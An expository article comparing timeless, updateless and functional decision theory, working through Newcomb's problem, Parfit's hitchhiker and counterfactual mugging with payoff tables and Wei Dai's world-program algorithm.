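# How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory differ

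## Background: what a decision theory computes

Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are three closely related theories of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed the first two in 2009 and 2010, largely on the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented FDT in 2017. In all three theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. The theories differ in whether the agent first updates its probabilities on what it has observed, and in whether it chooses a single act or a whole plan. Both differences are changes to a calculation that older decision theories also use.

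A decision theory computes the expected utility of an agent's options. In this literature, an agent is anyone or anything that can deliberate and act, and utility is a number measuring how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the orthodox view that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 and one in Cardiff has utility 1, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4.

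Most of the difficulty is in deciding which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The probability in the sum therefore has to be the probability of an outcome *if* the agent takes the option, and decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that "if".

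### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. She has since gone away. The dollar amounts stand for utilities.

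| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to do the calculation is to treat the choice as evidence about the prediction. The chance that the million is there is then 99% given that the agent takes one box, and 1% given that it takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
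- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff in this comparison as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The other way holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. Let p be the probability that the million is inside. The agent's choice cannot change p, so the same p goes into both lines.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
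- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better at every value of p.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first sum, in which each probability is the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give it the slogan "Choose the action with the best news value." The smoking lesion problem is the usual illustration of how news value can mislead. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. An agent who follows the plain version of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining cannot remove it. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who knows her own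 inclinations already has this evidence, so the act adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows a version of EDT repaired in this way smokes, but also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second sum and counts only what the act would cause. It is commonly formalized with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's act is one node. To suppose an act, one cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to the act, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is not downstream of the act, so p does not change. The lesion is not downstream either, so the agent smokes. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes the difference in statistical terms. EDT compares the average utility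 of people who actually perform each act, while CDT compares the averages that would result if an outside intervention set the act for everyone. In both cases the agent uses its own estimates of those averages.

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Causal theorists have to explain why one-boxers reliably leave rich, and they usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while holding that the act itself is irrational. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. He sides with CDT, but argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the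 original or the simulation, and CDT itself then favors one box.

### Supposing a different output

TDT, UDT and FDT rest on a different reading of the "if". Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with two identical deterministic agents who play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A causal reasoner assigns the other agent a fixed chance p of cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and so defects. But this calculation gives weight to cases in which one agent cooperates and its duplicate defects, which cannot happen because the same algorithm returns the same output on the same input. The alternative is to consider what follows from each output of the algorithm. If it returns "cooperate",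 both agents get 2, and if it returns "defect", both get 1, so it should return "cooperate".

This kind of supposition, that a fixed computation returns a particular output, is called a logical counterfactual. It also applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses an accurate model of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines a different sum on one display should imagine it on the other too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two systems that compute the same function both depend on its output.

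In Newcomb's problem, an agent who reasons with logical counterfactuals treats the prediction as varying with her decision, except in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT, whereas CDT holds the prediction fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, she holds the chance of cancer constant, as CDT does but EDT does not, because the lesion does not compute anything about her decision. She therefore smokes.

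No one has yet supplied a general method for working out what follows from such a supposition. A deterministic procedure returns only one output on a given input. If that output is in fact "one box", then supposing that it is "two boxes" means supposing something logically impossible, like a different answer to 6288 + 1048, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would deliver the needed probabilities. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein reported that no fully satisfactory formalization existed. Yudkowsky and Soares took a graph of the logical dependencies as given, and said that deriving one from observation and experiment was perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which aims at similar behavior using ordinary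 conditional probabilities, still describes the notion as "not yet mathematically well-defined". This gap matters less than it might seem for the puzzles that separate TDT, UDT and FDT, because the story usually makes clear which events vary with the agent's output.

### The formula and its adjustable parts

Yudkowsky and Soares write expected utility in a form general enough to cover all the theories so far. With "option" in place of their "action", it reads:

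EU(option) = Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(option ↪ oⱼ ; x)

Here o₁, o₂, … are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, and x is what the agent has observed. P(option ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ supposing the agent takes the option. The agent calculates the total for every option and takes the one with the highest total.

The hooked arrow stands for whichever kind of supposition a theory uses. EDT uses a conditional probability, CDT uses an intervention on the physical act, and TDT, UDT and FDT use a logical counterfactual.

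A second choice is whether to condition on the observation x. An updateful rule evaluates the options with probabilities conditioned on x, as EDT and CDT do in their standard forms. An updateless rule uses the probabilities the agent held before observing anything.

Decision theories also differ in the options they compare. An act-based rule compares single acts, such as taking one box, given the observation the agent has received. A policy-based rule compares policies, which are functions that assign an act to every observation the agent might receive. The agent then performs the act that the best policy assigns to its actual observation.

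In Newcomb's problem as told above, only the kind of supposition makes a difference. The agent learns nothing during the problem before choosing, so it has no observation to condition on, and a policy amounts to a single act.

### Policies and priors

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a small example that includes an observation. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies.

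| Act on heads | Act on tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose $10 | Choose $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Choose $10 | Choose $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose $20 | Choose $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose $20 | Choose $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The number of policies grows quickly. Three acts and ten possible observations already give 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

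The last column uses the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before it looks, which are 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. When an updateful agent sees heads, it raises the probability of heads to 1 and drops the tails column from its sum. An updateless agent that sees heads keeps both columns at 1/2, so it still counts what happens on tails. In the coin game this doesn't change the ranking of the four policies, because each pays the same either way.

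In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail story, the two sets of weights do lead to different acts. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus. If he deploys it, the agent will lose at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so he deploys it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. If the agent sees that the virus is out, updates on this and reasons causally, it pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Before the observation, however, the better policy is to refuse, because the researcher then never deploys the virus, whereas a policy of paying brings on the blackmail and costs $100 million. An agent that follows the better policy refuses even after seeing the virus. A causal theorist who selects policies in advance also refuses, so the result doesn't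 depend on logical counterfactuals, and a theory's treatment of observations is a separate choice from the kind of supposition it uses.

Soares and Fallenstein use "updateless" for policy selection itself, but a rule can weigh acts by the prior without selecting a whole policy. UDT 1.0, the first version of UDT, did this by comparing single acts for the one observation received. In LessWrong's words, it "simply drops the observations" from the probabilities. The observation still determines which output the agent is choosing, for example the output on heads rather than the output on tails.

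### The versions in order

TDT had a name before it was published. Dai wrote his own proposal because there seemed to be "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish it soon. The dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* and the posts themselves.

- August 13, 2009: Dai posts *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. It contains the rule now known as UDT 1.0.
- August 19, 2009: Yudkowsky sketches TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The full account, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), follows the next year.
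- February 18, 2010: Dai publishes UDT 1.1, which selects a policy where UDT 1.0 selected an act.
- October 13, 2017: Yudkowsky and Soares post *Functional Decision Theory*.

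## 2009 to 2010: timeless decision theory and what it does with observations

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarized TDT as the rule that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other instance or simulation of that computation. The agent works out what would follow if its computation returned each available act, then performs the act with the best expected result.

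TDT is fairly easy to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing informative before choosing. It is harder to apply when the agent has observed something that depends on its choice, such as what the predictor put in the box. Yudkowsky has given two different accounts of how TDT handles such cases.

### The rule and its graph

TDT uses causal graphs, as CDT does, but Yudkowsky added nodes that stand for the unknown results of known computations. He argued that a graph without these nodes gives wrong answers about two calculators solving the same problem. In a standard causal graph, two events that don't affect each other can be correlated through a common cause, and the correlation disappears for an observer who knows that cause completely. But an observer who has inspected every part of both calculators, without working out the answer, still expects the two displays to match.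 So the graph needs a node for the answer, with arrows to both displays.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) illustrates the mistake with two working machines that multiply the same large numbers. If one shows an odd third digit, the chance that the other shows an even one is effectively zero, yet a graph without the extra node still gives one half. Merging the two outputs into one node would also be wrong, because one of the machines might have a fault.

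A TDT agent treats its own decision as another result of this kind. As Altair describes it, the agent adds a node for the output of its decision algorithm, with arrows to its own act and to everything else that represents the same algorithm, and then intervenes on this node as a CDT agent intervenes on the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is downstream of the new node, so it changes along with the act.

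Cutting the arrows into the new node also blocks a faulty inference, which Yudkowsky described in a second post that month, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent can choose among acts A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and each act's value equals its number. The agent works out that A₇ is worth 7 and then considers A₆. Because it knows it always picks the best act, it reasons that if it picked A₆, A₆ would have to be worth at least 7, though A₆ is worth only 6. An agent that cuts the link between its output and the reasons for that output never draws this conclusion.

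The agent must still account for what influences its output, which it does by conditioning on the initial state of its own computation. In the smoking lesion problem, that state includes the agent's fondness for smoking, so its choice gives no further evidence about the lesion, and it smokes.

Yudkowsky's 2009 formula selects the act A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A ↪ O | rest of universe)

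where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O and the hooked arrow marks a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes TDT as an extension of causal networks in which the decision-maker is itself one of the represented computations.

Daniel Hintze, in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), wrote the rule with the observation made explicit. In the symbols used so far, it is:

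TDT(s) = the act a that maximizes Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(TDT(s) = a ↪ oⱼ | s)

Here s is what the agent has observed. TDT is act-based because the agent maximizes over acts, and it is updateful because s appears to the right of the vertical bar. Inside "TDT(s)", s only identifies which output the agent is choosing, as the observation does in UDT 1.0.

### Two ways to condition on an observation

Hintze's formula combines a supposition about the agent's output with a condition on what the agent has seen. The order in which the agent applies them does not matter if the output has no influence on the observation. This is always the case for a CDT agent, because a physical act cannot change what the agent saw before performing it. But a TDT agent's output can influence what it sees if a predictor has modeled the agent and arranged the scene accordingly, and the answer then depends on the order.

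- **Fixed-observation reading:** the agent supposes that its algorithm returns some act, then counts only the cases in which it still observes s. Whatever it sees stays as it is for every act it considers.
- **Recomputed-observation reading:** the agent first uses s to learn about things its output does not affect. It then supposes an output and recomputes everything downstream, including, if necessary, the observation itself.

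People recompute things they already know whenever they reason about how events might have gone. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on a website of explanatory articles, uses the stock example of the Kennedy assassination. To judge whether somebody else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't, one keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision, and works out what would have happened next. Everyone knows that Kennedy was shot, but nobody holds that fact fixed, because doing so would automatically make the answer "yes".

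On the recomputed-observation reading, a TDT agent applies the same method but starts by changing the output of a computation. Some consequences of that output happened before the agent acted.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The two readings differ on a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the predictor puts the million in its box if and only if she believes the agent would take just that box *upon seeing both boxes full*.

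The last few words matter because the agent might act differently if it sees a full box than if it sees an empty one. If the predictor never errs, the four possible policies have these outcomes.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty box | $0 |
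| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |

Whether the million is there depends only on what the agent plans to do if it sees the box full. Suppose the agent looks and sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other.

On the fixed-observation reading, the million is there whatever the agent supposes about its output. Taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. EDT and CDT agents do the same. As Arbital explains, an EDT agent that has seen the full box concludes that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, and doesn't regard two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty.

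On the recomputed-observation reading, the agent considers what would happen if its algorithm returned "both" on seeing a full box. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, so the agent would get $1,000 at most. If the algorithm returns "one", the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes one box and leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the money.

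If the predictor never errs, the fixed-observation calculation also requires a conditional probability that is undefined under the standard definition. An agent whose algorithm returns "both" would never see a full box, so an agent that sees one and supposes its algorithm returns "both" is conditioning on an event with probability zero under that supposition. The usual 99% predictor avoids this problem because a two-boxer occasionally finds the million.

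The recomputed sums also change a little with a fallible predictor. Suppose she makes the wrong forecast 1% of the time, and that the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the big one empty. If the agent was evenly undecided before looking, a full box tells it nothing about whether she erred this time, and the sums are:

- Output "one" on a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
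- Output "both" on a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The first figure is $10 higher than in the ordinary version, because an agent whose box is empty by mistake can now see that and collect the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* likewise reports that an FDT agent does better with transparent boxes than with an opaque one, because it has more information.

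On this reading, one-boxing depends on what the agent believed about itself beforehand. An agent that was certain it would take both boxes would infer from a full box that the predictor had erred. Its output does not affect whether she errs, so it holds the error fixed when it considers other outputs. If it then supposes that its algorithm returns "one", it computes that she would have wrongly forecast "both" and left the box empty, so it takes both. With a 1% error rate, the agent has to be about 99% sure in advance that it will take both for this to happen. Yudkowsky's formulation mostly avoids the difficulty by having the agent deliberate without yet knowing its own output, but the example shows that the rule "learn only what the choice does not affect" needs some care to apply.

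### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure as the transparent boxes problem, but its characters have more ordinary motives. In Arbital's version, an agent is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is entirely selfish and very good at detecting lies. He will take the agent to town only if he expects to receive $1,000 on arrival, and nothing can enforce a promise to pay. The agent is also selfish, attaches no value to keeping promises, and values its life at $1,000,000.

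Reaching town corresponds to seeing a full box, and refusing to pay corresponds to taking both boxes. If being left in the desert counts as $0, each payoff is $1,000 lower than its counterpart.

| Transparent boxes | Payoff | Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 | Reaches town, pays | $999,000 |
| Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 | Reaches town, refuses | $1,000,000 |
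| Empty box, takes both | $1,000 | Left in the desert | $0 |

Once in town, an agent on the fixed-observation reading takes its rescue as given and refuses to pay, since paying would only cost it $1,000. The driver can tell that it would refuse, so such an agent rarely gets to town. An agent on the recomputed-observation reading pays, because it reasons that if its algorithm returned "refuse" in town, the driver would have left it behind.

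Arbital explains this with two separate outputs of the agent's algorithm Q. Q(city) is what the agent does if it finds itself in town, and Q(desert) is what it does if the driver leaves it in the desert. The driver's forecast depends on Q(city). An agent already in town can vary Q(city) alone, leave everything Q(city) depends on unchanged, work out what follows, and find that not paying would have meant dying in the desert. It can get this answer without choosing a whole policy, although Arbital recommends choosing policies as the easiest approach to problems of this general type.

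### Which reading is TDT?

Yudkowsky's posts from August 2009 favor the recomputed-observation reading. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves and both older theories get wrong. In it, he also estimates that TDT, set up correctly, handles 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature. He is more explicit in the second post, where an agent that already knows some consequences of its output "will recompute what they would have been" under a different output. He calls this provision important for cases like the hitchhiker. In his version, the fare is $100 and the predictor has its usual name, Omega. The agent pays because it concludes that otherwise "Omega would have left me in the desert". He adds that the agent reaches this answer in one step and needs no prior commitment.

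Arbital comes to the same verdict on the hitchhiker and treats the transparent boxes as an equivalent problem, which implies one-boxing there.

Hintze's formula conditions on s, so people who sort these theories by their formulas classify TDT as updateful. But the formula doesn't show whether the agent conditions before or after it supposes an output. Yudkowsky's phrase "rest of universe" leaves the same question open. It can't mean everything other than the agent, because the predictor's forecast is part of the universe and has to vary with the supposed output for the agent to one-box even in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. The phrase presumably covers whatever isn't downstream of the computation. On that interpretation, the agent can recompute whether the million is in the box, whether or not it can see the money.

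Later work on classifying the theories tends to explain one-boxing with transparent boxes differently. MacDermott and colleagues represent FDT as an intervention on the agent's policy, without conditioning on what the agent has seen. They attribute the one-boxing to this lack of conditioning, not to logical causality, and say that an updateless version of CDT would one-box too. For the older theories, they use the fixed-observation approach, in which an agent that has seen the prediction can learn nothing more about it from its own decision. Adding the observation back to their FDT formula in the same way gives a rule that takes both boxes. Someone who has this kind of updating in mind will expect TDT to take both boxes as well.

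The disagreement is partly about what "update" means. Yudkowsky's 2009 writing supports the recomputed-observation reading much better, since he explicitly described the recomputation. The fixed-observation reading is closer to what conditioning usually means in an expected-utility formula, and it contrasts more neatly with updateless theories.

One argument for holding the observation fixed is that the agent can see the million, so it seems strange for it to give weight to a scenario in which the box is empty. Causal theorists would add that nothing it does now can remove the money. The argument against is that agents who reason this way seldom see the million at all. Yudkowsky wanted a theory to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to rewrite itself to follow another. A hitchhiker who expects to refuse to pay in town has good reason to want such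 a rewrite while still in the desert. The recomputing agent doesn't want one in this case, but it has to know which of its observations depend on its own algorithm, and TDT has no general procedure for determining that. According to Arbital, it is doubtful that TDT's graphs can represent much beyond the same algorithm running in two places.

### Problems where the payoff depends on behavior

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky limited his claim that TDT is reflectively consistent to problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes and not on the algorithm behind it. This excludes problems in which a predictor punishes agents simply for running TDT.

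A commenter on the post soon gave a less artificial exception. A player must submit a program to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other programs run TDT and can read its source code. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the player submits a program that runs CDT, and each TDT program has an even chance of meeting that program or another TDT program. Cooperating gives a TDT program an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Defecting gives it only 1, because the other TDT program would defect too. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program defects against it and gets 6. A submitted TDT program would have got only 5, so even a player who follows TDT does better to submit CDT. Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma and replied that he had meant the original theory for cases where others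 respond directly to the agent's decision. Here the TDT programs respond to how the submitted program's decision depends on theirs.

According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updateful version of TDT is suited to problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received. Updateless theories also cover problems in which the payoff can depend on what the agent would do given inputs it never receives.

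The ordinary Newcomb's problem meets the narrower condition because the agent receives one input, the description of the setup, and the predictor forecasts what the agent does on that input. Parfit's hitchhiker does not meet it, because a hitchhiker left behind has received only the input "desert", but the driver's decision depends on what the hitchhiker would have done on the input "city". Similarly, if an agent finds the transparent box empty, that is because of what it would have done had the box been full.

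In a LessWrong discussion a few years after the original posts, Yudkowsky drew the boundary in the same place, putting both Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes outside TDT's problem class and inside UDT's. He gave the hitchhiker left in the desert as his reason. A problem class of this sort marks where a theory is sure to do as well as possible, and the theory may still give the best answer to some problems outside it. So his remark need not contradict the 2009 posts, although one reader took it to mean that TDT cannot handle the hitchhiker. For the same reason, Arbital's page that derives payment from Q(city) alone is compatible with its page that gives a class excluding the hitchhiker. Still, the remark makes it harder to cite Yudkowsky as holding that TDT simply solves the hitchhiker problem.

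On either reading, a TDT agent keeps what it has learned about things its output does not affect. If it sees a fair coin land tails, it stops considering what would have happened on heads, because supposing a different output from its algorithm does not change how the coin landed. This is harmless unless someone pays out on heads according to what the agent would do on tails, as in counterfactual mugging, the problem that motivated dropping the update altogether.

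## August 2009: updateless decision theory and counterfactual mugging

Dai's first version of UDT solved a problem that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had posted five months earlier. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega, a predictor the agent knows to be completely honest, says it has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

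Nesov ruled out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worthless. It learned of the game only after the toss, so it could not bind itself beforehand, for example with a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it refused. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random coin would land heads in some real branch of the universe, and he did not want the agent to pay in order to benefit a copy of itself there.

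Other people had come close to the same puzzle. A commenter on Nesov's post traced a version of it to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains a related dilemma, which Yudkowsky summarized in July 2009. In this transparent-box problem, one box holds $1 million only if Omega predicts that the agent would take just that box whether it looks full or empty. Omega errs 1% of the time, so an agent that would take just that box in either case sometimes finds it empty, and must then still leave behind the $1,000 in the other box.

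### Why TDT refuses

Before the toss, a plan to pay loses $100 in one case and gains $10,000 in the other:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

A plan to refuse gives $0 either way. Once the agent has seen tails and updated, the weights change and so does the answer.

| | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 |
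| After updating on tails | 0 | 1 | −$100 | $0 |

A TDT agent ends up in the bottom row on either reading of how it treats observations, because nothing it computes affects the coin. The coin stays tails if the agent holds its observation fixed, and it is still tails for every output if the agent recomputes the scene for each one, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. Omega's forecast does vary with the output, but on tails Omega pays nothing regardless of the forecast.

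Yudkowsky included the problem, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in a list of those he could not solve. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted a formal way to decide "as if" he did not know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he did know.

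Some readers thought TDT's verdict was less clear. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records that TDT's answer "seems undefined". A short thread, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), attributes this to gaps in the theory's specification and reports Nesov's view that one can set TDT up by hand to pay. This involves drawing the agent's graph so that it includes the heads world as something the agent still cares about after seeing tails. In a discussion under *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, a commenter who defends this construction concedes that TDT does not arrive at such a graph naturally. An agent with that graph has effectively stopped updating on the coin, so its paying is weak evidence that TDT itself pays.

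### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* has the reader imagine being an AI's decision algorithm and work out what to return. The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which is a string of bits recording all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string, Y.
2. The agent also has a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A world-program is a computer program that describes one way the whole universe might be. If the universe contains the agent, the program runs S as a subroutine somewhere inside it.
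3. For each possible Y, the agent supposes that S returns Y on input X and asks how every world-program would then run. It usually cannot work this out with certainty, so its "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each combination of execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on.
4. The agent multiplies the utility of each combination by its probability, adds up the results for each Y, and returns the Y with the highest total.

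In symbols, the value of an output Y is

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

where the sum runs over the combinations of histories.

The third step also covers world-programs that don't call S directly. Such a program might contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output, and the choice of Y affects it too. Omega's model of the agent is one such subroutine, since it need not be a copy of the agent's code as long as its result depends on what S returns.

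The probabilities P_Y cover only the agent's uncertainty about how given programs run. Its uncertainty about which program describes the real universe is represented in the utility function, which evaluates all the programs' histories together. If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a separate utility for each history and a fixed weight for each program, which serves as that program's prior probability.

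After receiving X, an updateful agent would set the weight of every world-program in which it never receives X to zero, then scale up the remaining weights until they summed to 1. Dai's algorithm does not do this. If a program never calls S on X and doesn't depend on S's output for X in any other way, it runs identically for every Y and adds the same amount to every total, so the agent can ignore it without changing its weight.

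Striking out a program can change the decision only if the program never gives the agent the input X but still depends on what the agent *would* return on X. An updateful agent discards such a program, whereas Dai's agent keeps it at full weight. The heads world in the mugging is such a program. In another of Dai's examples, about drawing balls from an urn, his rule gives the same predictions as ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

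Written in the same form as the formula for TDT, with s for the observation, the rule is:

UDT 1.0(s) = the act a that maximizes Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(UDT 1.0(s) = a ↪ oⱼ)

This formula omits the "| s" that ends the probability in TDT's formula. A LessWrong explainer, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), accordingly describes the essence of UDT as maximizing unconditional expected utility.

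The two theories also differ in how they suppose that the agent gives a particular output. TDT intervenes on a node in a causal graph, while LessWrong describes UDT 1.0 as closer to EDT, with the agent conditioning on its own output but not on its observations. This doesn't matter in the mugging, because Omega's forecast varies with the agent's output under either method. The theories give different answers there only because TDT updates on what the agent observes.

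Dai left large parts of the algorithm unfinished. He called maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder, and he said that translating ordinary preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs was a major open problem. For simplicity, he described the search over outputs as brute force. The post does not use the name "updateless decision theory", as Timelines Wiki points out. Six days after the post appeared, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems.

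### The mugging as a world-program

Dai's first example was Nesov's problem. In Dai's program, the agent is asked for the money on heads, so the version below swaps heads and tails to match Nesov's. The agent starts with $100, and the program runs once for each side of the coin.

- **Tails:** the program runs S on the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", the agent's balance falls by $100.
- **Heads:** the program runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on the input "tails". If the prediction is "give $100", the balance rises by $10,000.

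With a perfect predictor, the output "give $100" leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Any other output leaves it with $100 in both cases. The difference is the same $4,950 as before. The agent chooses to give after Omega has told it that the coin landed tails, without having to recall a promise or consult an earlier plan.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Dai required only that choosing to give should make a favorable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". To find the margin, let q be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and suppose it is equally good at predicting payers and refusers. Relative to the starting balance, the expected gains are:

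- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q − $50
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000q

Paying has the higher expected value when $10,000q is greater than $5,050, so when Omega's accuracy q is above 50.5%. At that threshold, Omega predicts payment for 50.5% of payers and 49.5% of refusers, a difference of one percentage point. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 on average and refusing is worth $50.

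With Yudkowsky's stakes, the threshold falls to 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem. In both games, the agent gives up $1,000 to improve its chance of getting $1 million. In the mugging, a fair coin decides whether the agent faces the cost or has a chance at the prize. This halves the expected value of both, so it doesn't change the threshold.

Omega asks for nothing on heads, so the agent has only one decision to make, and choosing an act is the same as choosing a policy. UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent has a choice to make after heads and another after tails, a problem Dai fixed in 2010.

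### The case for paying

Agents who refuse to pay Omega would often have agreed if someone had asked them earlier. LessWrong explains when they would have agreed, assuming that Omega predicts by scanning and simulating the agent.

| When the agent can commit itself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans it | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before it learns the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
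| After it learns that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

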